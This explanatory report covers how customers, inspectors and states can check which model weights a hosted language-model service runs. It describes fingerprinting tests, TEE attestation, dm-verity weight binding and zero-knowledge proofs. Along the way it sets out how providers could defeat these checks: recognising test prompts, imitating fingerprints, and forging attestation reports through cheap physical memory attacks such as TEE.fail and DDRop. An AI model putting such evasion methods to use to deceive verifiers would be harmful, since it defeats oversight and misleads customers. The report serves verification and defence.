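All of these tests need trusted reference answers. Anyone with enough hardware can produce them for an open-weight model. For a closed model, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. This can reveal that something has changed, but not which weights were running on either date. A reseller's customer can use the official service as a reference, but then has to trust that service. An inspector with access to the secret weights can save a large set of reference answers during the inspection.

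Even when a model has no public reference, outside testing can reveal that it resembles another model. Writer, a software company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own proprietary model, but Bruckner measured a distance of only 0.141 between its answers and those of an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as between two samples from a single model. The measurement doesn't show why the answers are so similar.

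A provider that recognises the test can also send it to the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary prompts to make the test hard to recognise, but did not check whether a provider could spot them. Bruckner argues that testers can reword the one-word questions endlessly, but leaves an experiment on rewording to future work. A provider may be able to pass the test even without recognising it. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a weaker model can be made to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

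A pass is also evidence only about the kind of prompt the tester used. The equality test found no difference between the official Gemini-2.5-flash and any of the three resellers' versions on competition mathematics, but it found a difference at all three on two sets of harmful requests. Inspectors often care most about rare decisions, such as whether the model helps with a dangerous request. A provider could switch models only for dangerous requests, and a test that used other prompts would not reveal it. Rare random switching is also hard to catch. If a provider diverts 1% of requests at random, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 requests in a test will reach the substitute.

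The result also does not cover later requests. In trials, the equality test missed 18.7% of known substitutions and the fingerprints missed 5%. These figures apply only to the answers the testers had collected. The audit of 17 resellers could not establish whether they changed models over time, and four of them had closed by the time the study came out.

Despite these weaknesses, outside testing has the large advantage that customers can do it without the provider's help. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, only the equality test let customers check on their own which model a service runs. With some help, a tester can get evidence that is harder to fake. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor choose a secret set of words for each model and train a small add-on that makes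 the model use those words slightly more often. The add-on works only on the summary of the model's reasoning that users see next to the answer. The auditor can later count the words in a summary and check whether they fit the named model. A provider could still pass this check by writing the summary with the named model and the answer with another.

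## How does a chip report which weights it has loaded?

In remote attestation, the provider's hardware signs a report identifying the software it loaded at startup. In several well-known systems, the report identifies only the program that loads the weights, so the verifier also needs a way to establish which weights that program loaded.

The report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. Developers no longer need to write such software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because newer processors can run an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) inside a TEE. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*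 explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the host's operating system out, while the software inside runs normally. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

### From a key in the chip to an encrypted connection

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted that runs in such virtual machines. The procedure in Cohere's *Remote Attestation* is typical:

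1. During manufacture, the chip maker builds a secret signing key into the chip. Certificates from the maker let anyone check signatures that depend on that key.
2. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a public encryption key. The software inside the TEE generated that key at start-up and keeps the matching private key in protected memory.
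5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its request with the public key from the report.

With *m* for the measurement, *r* for the nonce and *k* for the public key, the report is

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\; r,\; k).$$

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a provider could save a genuine report made while it was running the right software, and send it again after switching to different software.

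The encryption key prevents a larger version of the toy provider's trick, in which the provider keeps one machine running the inspected weights to produce reports and sends customers' requests to another. The second machine can't read the requests because only the first has the private key. The first machine also encrypts its answers before they leave the TEE, which gives the customer evidence of where they came from.

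The honest machine could still forward the decrypted requests elsewhere if its software contained an instruction to do so. The measurement rules this out only if someone knows which software it corresponds to and has read that software. Cohere publishes its source code and builds it reproducibly, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same files and can compare their measurements with the expected ones. A published measurement is much less useful without published code. For *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype that compared the running machine with a measurement they had published. But the prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's code was closed, and they acknowledge that users of the demonstration had to trust Azure.

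The verifier also has to decide who checks the report. Cohere does this in two ways, depending on the processor. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's own computer sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, which Cohere calls the *background check* model. On Intel machines, which use the *passport* model, a service called Intel Trust Authority sends the challenge, checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the customer's program then checks. The background check uses a new nonce every time the customer's program fetches the encryption key. A passport stays valid for a few minutes, so the customer relies on a slightly older check, and also has to trust Intel to have done it properly. Intel will also supply attestation reports for the software that issued the token, which the customer can check.

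Neither arrangement updates the measurement. A machine that started a month ago will sign today's nonce together with a month-old measurement. The report shows that a machine which started with the right software is still running, but not what that software has loaded since.

### Adding the GPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so the verifier needs reports from both the processor and the GPU. The inference program runs on the processor, where it turns the text into tokens, copies the weights to the GPU and launches each calculation on the GPU. The verifier needs the processor's report to know which program is sending work to the GPU, and the GPU's report to rule out a debugging mode that would let the provider read or alter the GPU's memory.

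NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, as Biderman and colleagues note. The GPU signs its own report with a built-in key. The report contains measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver, and shows that confidential mode is on and debugging is off. Cohere has an NVIDIA service compare these measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. So even on the AMD path, where the customer's computer checks the processor directly, the customer depends on NVIDIA to check the GPU.

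The links between the chips need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on the newer B200. The processor and GPU encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the GPUs also encrypt their traffic with one another.

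A GPU without such features can still be attached to a processor's TEE, with the processor or the host's control software blocking anything else from accessing the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) calls this option "not airtight" because the weights and requests travel to the GPU unencrypted.

When the GPU is included, the verifier receives a report from each of the two chips, and the link between them is encrypted. The GPU's report covers firmware, driver and settings, so it is the same whichever model is in its memory.

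### The weights arrive after the measurement

The hardware takes its measurement when the virtual machine starts, but the inference program reads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open-weight models inside TEEs, writes that "attestation measures launch state, not runtime state."

Suppose the toy provider's software has a hash of 26. The provider starts exactly that software inside a genuine TEE, but puts the cheaper model on the disk. The chip signs a report with the measurement 26, the customer's check succeeds, and the cheaper model answers the request.

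One remedy is to put the weights into the virtual machine's starting image, so that the hardware measures them with everything else. The provider then needs a separate image for every model, each up to hundreds of gigabytes. Checking a signature on the weights after downloading them is simpler, but the provider controls the disk and can change the weights after the check.

Another remedy is to keep measuring after start-up. Intel TDX has four registers for this purpose, which software can add to but can't overwrite. Each addition replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new event:

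$$\text{register}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{register}_{\text{old}},\; \text{event}).$$

If the inference program hashes the weights before using them and adds the hash to a register, every later report will include it. The provider can't erase the entry without restarting the machine. But the register contains only what the program adds, so the verifier has to know that the program records every file it loads. The record lets a verifier notice that the wrong weights are running, but doesn't stop them from running.

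### How Modelwrap ties the weights to the measurement

Before the machine starts, Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap fixes which weights the machine may load. It downloads a specific version of a model, packs the files into a read-only disk image and computes the Merkle root of that image. The provider then puts the root into the kernel command line, the settings the core of the operating system receives when it boots. The hardware includes these settings in its measurements.

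While the machine is running, a component of Linux called dm-verity checks every block that the inference program reads from the disk. If a block is inconsistent with the root hash, the program gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

With the toy hash, the hardware would combine the software's 26 with the root of the inspected weights, 73. That gives 78 + 511 = 589, so the measurement is 89. There are three obvious ways for the provider to cheat:

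| What the provider does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes a weight in block C from 64 to 65 | dm-verity recomputes the path as 58, 40, 36. The result isn't 73, so the read fails. |
| Changes the weight and also puts 36 in the boot settings | The read succeeds, but the measurement is now 30 (78 + 252 = 330). |
| Removes dm-verity from the software | The software's hash is no longer 26, so the measurement changes. |

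The report therefore has to cover both the expected hash and the code that enforces it. If it covered only one, the provider could get around the check.

The largest model in Tinfoil's tests was Kimi K2, at 554 GB. Modelwrap uses blocks of 4 KB, or 4,096 bytes, so the number of blocks is

$$\frac{554 \times 10^9}{4096} \approx 135 \text{ million}.$$

The toy tree joins hashes in pairs, but Modelwrap's tree has an arity of 128, which means that each node has up to 128 children. A 32-byte hash fits into a 4,096-byte block exactly 128 times. Dividing by 128 and rounding up at each level gives the number of blocks needed to store the hashes:

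| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights and other model files | 135,253,906 |
| Hashes, level 1 | 1,056,672 |
| Hashes, level 2 | 8,256 |
| Hashes, level 3 | 65 |
| Hashes, level 4 | 1 |

The root is the hash of the single block at the top. The tree needs four levels of hashes, so checking any block takes at most five hash computations. If the tree joined hashes in pairs, it would need 28 levels. The four levels contain 1,064,994 blocks, or about 4.4 GB. That is 0.8% of the model's size, which matches the extra storage that Tinfoil measured.

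Building the image for Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the provider has to do this only once per version. The checks made loading a model from a fast disk take about 80% longer when nothing was already in the computer's memory. This delay normally occurs once, when the server starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, inference runs at full speed because there are no more disk reads for dm-verity to check.

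dm-verity checks bytes as they are read from the disk, but not what the inference program does with them afterwards. The program could round the weights to 4 bits while loading them, or combine them with an adapter. It could also fetch a second model over the network, since dm-verity checks only its own disk. If the software included any of these features from the start, its measurement would still match the published value.

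The verifier therefore still needs to know what the measured software does. Tinfoil makes this easier by running the standard version of vLLM, which many people use and examine. The provider also mustn't be able to alter the weights in GPU memory from outside, which depends on how trustworthy the hardware is.

What people can learn from the root depends on who can compute it. Anyone can download the same version of an open-weight model, run Modelwrap on it and compare the result with the value in the attestation report. If the model is secret, customers can check that the root stays the same over time, but not which model it represents. An inspector with access to the secret files can compute the root and tell others which value to expect. The image includes the model's configuration files, so the root also covers some of the things other than weights that can change the model's behaviour.

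### What outsiders can check in other systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log where Apple records the measurement of every software release and can't remove an entry without detection. The user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurement is in the log. Apple also promised to publish the software images, normally within 90 days, so that researchers could study the operating system, applications and other programs.

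Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the device's rule for accepting a server program *B* as

$$A(B) = \text{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \;\land\; m(B) \in \mathcal{L},$$

where *m*(*B*) is the program's measurement and 𝓛 is the log. The rule makes it hard for Apple to run unlisted software secretly, but it accepts any listed program. To show what this allows, Husain and Nguyen built two small servers that process photographs and put both in a log of their own. The servers returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs and passed the same checks. One of them also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. They used a simulated chip key and don't claim that Apple does anything of the kind. But the rule would work the same way for weights. If two listed releases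 loaded different models, the device would accept either.

Apple applies the same integrity protection to "all code and model assets", which should prevent someone who breaks into a server from quietly altering the weights. But this protects the model Apple chose from tampering by others, and an outsider has no copy to compare it with. The research tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let people boot a release on their own Mac and run inference there on "demonstration models".

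Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They found a way to send their own questions to the service and tested its model between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple's new model was announced in January, so they needed to know whether the one they were testing had changed. Although the service is designed around attestation, they had to check this from outside by resending some of their earlier requests, which gave the same results. They also point out that Apple's builds aren't reproducible, so outsiders can study the compiled programs but can't confirm that these came from the source code Apple has released.

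In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data, the attestation will rely on hardware from at least two makers, so that a flaw in one maker's chips is less likely to defeat it. Apple again promised to publish all the compiled programs.

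The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic deliberately separates the program from the weights. It assumes that the model's owner, the user and the cloud company don't trust one another. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a general-purpose loader runs inside the TEE. The loader sends its attestation report to a key server, which checks the measurement and releases the key that decrypts the weights. All the parties can read the loader's source code and rebuild it to confirm that the compiled version matches.

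Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the same loader can run different models. This is convenient for the provider, but the measurement stays the same when the model changes, so a user who checks the report learns which loader is running but not which model it has loaded. The key server can distinguish between models if each has its own key. They also recommend logging every use of the keys to detect theft. Such a log could also be evidence of which model a machine loaded, if someone other than the provider kept it.

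Cohere's list of what the hardware measures includes the firmware, the operating system kernel, the inference program, the rules for which programs may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the weights. The inference program could contain a hash of the weights and enforce it, much as Modelwrap does, but Cohere doesn't describe such a check.

| System | Can outsiders check the software? | Can outsiders check the weights? |
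|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil, open-weight model | Yes, by comparing measurements | Yes, by recomputing the root |
| Tinfoil, secret model | Yes, by comparing measurements | Only that they stay the same, unless someone with the files computes the root |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Yes, by studying published binaries | No |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Yes, if the loader is open source | No, because one loader serves many models |
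| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Yes, by rebuilding it from source | Not with the measurements Cohere lists |

Google's Private AI Compute offered less than any of these when it launched. Google had an outside auditor review the design and said it planned to add further attestation later.

Most of these systems are built to keep data secret, so they leave out the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* aims to improve "the security of our model weights and of our users' data". NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party must not be able to see. The company operating the machines, for example, must have no access to unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The loader therefore has to keep the data inside the TEE, but it doesn't matter which model it runs. The model's owner already knows which weights it encrypted, so a check on the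 weights is useful mainly to someone who doesn't trust the owner.

Providers may still install the necessary hardware to keep users' data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a roughly 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. A provider that already runs attested machines could add a root hash to the measured settings with little extra overhead, as Modelwrap demonstrates. Persuading the provider to let an inspector compute that hash from the secret weights would be harder.

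### What confidential mode costs

Running a model in confidential mode can reduce a server's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending largely on the software. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a single machine with eight B200 GPUs with the mode on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two models on the older H100, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested H100s and ordinary processors.

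| Source | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched and well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
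| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Processors only | Under 10% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 3-billion-parameter model | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.3% |

The GPU does arithmetic about as fast with confidential mode on as with it off. The delay comes from encrypting what passes between the chips. On the B200, each command from the processor to launch work took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 of these commands at every step. Confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled all the work of a step into one command.

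This may explain much of the spread in the table. A small model finishes each calculation quickly, so the fixed delay for each command takes up a larger share of the time. The 17.7% and 21.1% losses on the H100 could also come more from the software than from the chip, though the test didn't separate the two. Using several GPUs adds a second slowdown, because they have to encrypt the data they exchange. Better software can't remove all of it, but splitting a model over fewer GPUs reduces it.

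These figures don't include the attestation itself. Biderman and colleagues found that checking the processor and GPU added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. That would be a nuisance for a single short question but hardly matters in a long session.

Confidential mode can also make it harder for a verifier to check a model by repeating its work on ordinary GPUs. The mode disables a feature that lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once, so some routines that add up results across GPUs have to use a different method. If that method changes the order of addition, the same weights may produce slightly different numbers on the verifier's GPUs.

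## What must be trusted before a hardware report means anything?

A report can carry a valid signature and still be false, because the signature shows only that somebody used a key certified by the chip maker. To conclude that the inspected weights are running, the verifier has to assume five other things.

| What the verifier takes for granted | What the verifier would wrongly believe if it failed |
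|---|---|
| Only genuine chips hold the signing keys. | A protected chip produced the report. Anyone with a key could have written it on any computer. |
| The firmware isolates the TEE and measures its software correctly. | The measurement describes the software that is running. The operator could have changed that software or made the number up. |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine. | The operator can't read or alter the TEE's memory. The operator could have swapped the weights after the check, or copied a signing key. |
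| The compiled program matches the published source code. | The program does what the source code says. It could contain an extra instruction to load another model. |
| The list of acceptable measurements is right. | A match means the inspected weights are running. The list could include a program that loads something else. |

In the toy example, the verifier expects a measurement of 89. If any of the first three assumptions fails, the provider may be able to show a signed report containing 89 while serving the cheaper model. If either of the last two fails, the chip reports 89 correctly, but the verifier is wrong about what it means.

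### Keys and firmware

The first assumption depends on a few companies, mainly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. As MIRI notes, anyone who has a chip's key, or the power to certify a new one, can sign a report containing any measurement, even without the chip. A government might be able to demand such keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, says the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023. Such a letter orders the recipient to hand over records and keep the order secret. The post suggests that a letter could reach the root keys of Intel or AMD, but concedes that this is speculative, because outsiders don't know which keys the companies keep.

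Firmware has failed more visibly. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's server platforms that let a malicious host forge attestation reports using software alone. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported another way for a host to forge AMD's reports. Intel (2026) also released fixes for high-severity flaws in its TDX firmware in August.

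Chip makers can usually fix firmware flaws with an update, so the verifier should check the firmware version in each report and reject vulnerable versions as soon as a fix is out. This check doesn't help against a flaw that only the operator knows about.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Chip makers designed TEEs largely for cloud customers who want to keep the cloud company's administrators out of their data. These customers normally assume that nobody will attach equipment to the server. That assumption is fairly safe at a large data centre. An intruder would have to get past armed guards and biometric checks, install the equipment on a running machine and come back for the results. Employees who tried it would need several colleagues to keep quiet, and one whistleblower could ruin the company's business.

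An inspector who suspects a provider of swapping models can't assume that the hardware is physically secure. If the provider owns the machine, it employs the guards and can take a server out of the rack for a month. Unlike a thief, the provider already has the weights and needs a false report. Attacks that only read protected memory can help it forge one, because the secrets they expose can include the keys that sign reports.

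Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly shown that physical access defeats these protections at low cost:

| Finding | Hardware affected | Assumption that failed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Outside software can't reach protected memory | About $10 |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, older memory | Outside software can't reach protected memory | Under $50 |
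| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX, older memory | Encryption hides what is in memory | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, current memory | Encryption hides what is in memory | About $1,000 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current memory | The processor always reads the latest data | Under $200 |

eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the costs for Battering RAM and WireTap. The Ritual post puts TEE.fail at the same price as WireTap, and says that it took about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers used it to forge an Intel report full of nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at the highest trust level. A provider could presumably have put the right measurements in just as easily.

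DDRop is the most worrying of the five for an inspector. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data. The researchers overwrote the start-up measurement, so an attacker-controlled virtual machine could pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the hardware, and a provider that owns the server has both.

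The prices don't include the expertise an attack requires, but the DDRop team said it would publish its designs and code, so later attackers will need less of it. When TEE.fail came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because a provider forging reports about its own machines would leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

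### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommended a stronger memory-protection mode, available on newer processors, against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel kept that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

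AMD sometimes fixes flaws that physical attacks exploit. It released firmware updates against BadRAM, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025 updates for another flaw that required physical access, though AMD considered that one out of scope too.

NVIDIA was affected indirectly because its GPU attestation relies on a TEE in the processor. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers explain that breaking that TEE let them break the GPU attestation too. They had told NVIDIA in June 2025. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the company acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a public statement.

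Chip makers can reasonably treat physical attacks as "out of scope" for ordinary cloud customers, but protection against those attacks is what matters most to an inspector, and the makers don't claim to provide it. Some people who recommend TEEs overlook this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's description of hardware enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access", which the chip makers' own statements contradict.

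### Keeping the owner away from the hardware

The most practical remedy is to put the machine where the provider can't tamper with it unnoticed. The provider could rent servers from a cloud company that the verifier trusts more, or let inspectors seal the racks and run the cameras. Tamper-resistant chips would also help. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building in such protection, though apparently in its Versal Gen 2 programmable chips and not in its server processors.

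The verifier also has to know that a report came from the guarded machine, which many reports don't show. Google publishes the compiled firmware that its cloud uses for confidential virtual machines. According to the Ritual post, anyone could run that firmware on an Intel machine in a basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. Amazon's and Microsoft's reports already carry their cloud company's signature. Intel has designed a standard way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools had not shipped when the post appeared. The Proof of Cloud alliance instead has human witnesses check the processors one at a time.

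A signed statement of a machine's location is useful only if the signer is not the party being checked. If a provider runs its own data centre, its signature confirms only that the machine is in a place where the provider can tamper with it.

A related weakness affects the report's encryption key, which is supposed to tie the customer's requests to the checked machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that with all seven, a client could still check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a compromised one. The protocol checks which software is running but not which machine it runs on. The weakness affects products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

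### Revoking keys and combining vendors

When a signing key leaks, the chip maker can revoke it so that reports signed with it no longer pass verification. It can also warn verifiers about a whole type of chip. In March 2026, a researcher claimed to have extracted a key from an older, low-end Intel platform. Intel (2026) said it would update its attestation service to link the affected chips to a security advisory, and that TDX was unaffected.

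Both measures work only if someone discovers the leak, and a provider that has secretly copied a key from its own server has no reason to report it. Even if the maker replaces the key, the provider can extract the new one in the same way, because TEE.fail exploits a hardware weakness that will remain for the life of the machine.

A verifier can also require reports from several makers' chips at once, as Apple plans to do for some of its servers. This helps only if the verifier insists on every report, because a verifier who accepts a report from any one of three makers is exposed to the flaws of all three.

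Another option is to have several independent operators process the same request and compare their answers. According to the Ritual post, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false answer, so adding operators makes the check stronger. But each operator with access to secret data is another place it can leak from. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, but a company with secret weights would probably object. When comparing answers, the verifier also has to allow for chips that round numbers differently.

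### Software that anyone can rebuild

A measurement identifies a compiled program, not the source code that people read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever compiles the program can add code that isn't in the source, so nobody else can rely on a program that the provider compiled alone. They prefer a reproducible build like Cohere's, which every party can check for itself. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into the image that the TEE loads. Where this isn't possible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or everyone can rely on a version that a third party has built and others have checked.

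Google Cloud customers can confirm that their machine runs the firmware file Google intended. But Google hasn't released the source code, so customers can't reproduce the build and would have to reverse-engineer the file to learn what it does.

A reproducible build can still contain a back door if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described this danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler can add a back door to the programs it compiles, and add the code that does this to every new version of itself, with no trace in any source code. If the inspector and the provider of the toy model both used such a compiler, they would both get the hash 26, and both copies would have the back door. To catch it, they could rebuild the compiler with an unrelated one and see whether the results still agree.

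The measurement may also leave things out. MIRI cites an audit of WhatsApp's system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. Start-up options and other unmeasured settings can change what a program does, including which weights it loads.

Someone then has to decide which measurements to accept and keep that list current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can start an old version with a known flaw if its measurement is still on the list. They also note that anyone who can edit the rules for releasing a model's decryption key can, in effect, decrypt the model. Similarly, anyone who can add an entry to a list of approved models can approve a substitution. Verifiers are therefore safer getting the expected value from the inspector than from the provider.

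### When neither state trusts the other's chips

States that want to check each other's AI systems face more severe versions of all these problems. MIRI's analysis, which gives its author's own views, covers a treaty under which auditors use attestation to check what a country's data centres run. A commercial cheat wants to save money, while a government that cheats may have months of access to the machines beforehand, influence over chip makers and a large intelligence service.

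Suppose country A runs a model and country B wants to check it. If A's companies made the chips, A could obtain the chips' keys and sign any report it liked. If B's companies made them, B could trust the keys at first, but A has the machines and could extract the keys. A would also worry that B had hidden a back door in the chips to steal the model's weights. MIRI thinks relying only on chip makers from one country is probably unacceptable.

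Requiring a signature from each side's hardware makes forgery harder, because A would need help from its own chipmaker and would also have to break B's chip. But TEE.fail and DDRop suggest that breaking B's chip is cheap for anyone with physical access to the machine, so the two signatures can't replace physical protection. B would still want its own people at A's data centres, or the machines kept in a country that both sides accept.

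In the longer run, the two sides could use chips whose designs are public. OpenTitan and Caliptra already provide open designs for security components, and some commercial products use them. But neither side could easily confirm that a factory had followed the design, and MIRI notes that if they sent an auditor to check, they would have to trust the auditor instead. Each chip could also derive its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, so that no manufacturer has to create and store it. The Ritual post describes one such project as a four-year research programme.

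MIRI calls the chip makers' control of keys the biggest open question. It is more hopeful about the other weaknesses, which it expects years of testing and repair to reduce. DDRop, which appeared three months after that analysis, is an example of the testing MIRI has in mind and a sign of how much repair remains.

A treaty would need something else that attestation doesn't provide. A report covers one virtual machine, and the operator could start another beside it with a different model. MIRI gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the time it needs to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, is

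$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}.$$

Even if every report from 99% of the chips is true, auditors would need evidence from outside the chips, such as measurements of the site's electricity use and network traffic, to find the remaining 1%. MIRI doubts that anyone yet knows how to make these measurements precise enough.

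## Can a zero-knowledge proof replace trust in hardware?

Attestation stops being reliable once the provider can tamper with the chip that signs the report. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, because a provider that tampers with its own hardware still can't prove a false statement. The provider commits to its weights and attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone can check with ordinary software that the answer came from those weights.

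Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced a prototype called FlashProve, suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could expose a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters replies on their way to the user. It also suggests that they could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The main obstacle is that proving an answer still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing it.

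### What the proof states

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out the statement exactly. Everyone knows the architecture *A*, the input *x*, the output *y* and the commitment *c*. The weights *W* stay secret. The proof shows that

$$\text{there is some } W \text{ such that } \mathrm{Com}(W) = c \ \text{ and } \ A(W, x) = y.$$

In words, some set of weights opens the commitment and makes this architecture return this output on this input. The verifier runs a program that checks the proof against *A*, *x*, *y* and *c*, then accepts or rejects it.

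*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties that make such a check useful. *Completeness* means an honest provider's proof always passes. *Soundness* means a provider with realistic computing power has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. *Zero knowledge* means the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the input and output reveal.

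Kang and colleagues ask for a stronger kind of soundness, called knowledge soundness, which means the proof has to show that the provider actually has suitable weights, not just that such weights exist. In the toy model, the root stays at 73 if block C holds 65 and 80, so a provider running those altered weights could truthfully say that some weights match the root and give this output. Even with a secure hash, other files with the same hash exist, although nobody can find one.

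To show that a proof system is zero-knowledge, cryptographers write a simulator, a program that produces realistic-looking proofs without access to the weights. If nobody can tell its proofs from real ones, the real ones can't reveal the weights. The simulator can produce these proofs only because it chooses the verifier's random questions itself, which a real provider can't do.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

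Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s can check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the toy model's first layer, which holds blocks A and B, processes the inputs (1, 3) and (2, 1) together. The provider reports this product:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}12&45\\30&81\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{X}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}147&69\\273&141\end{pmatrix}}_{Y}$$

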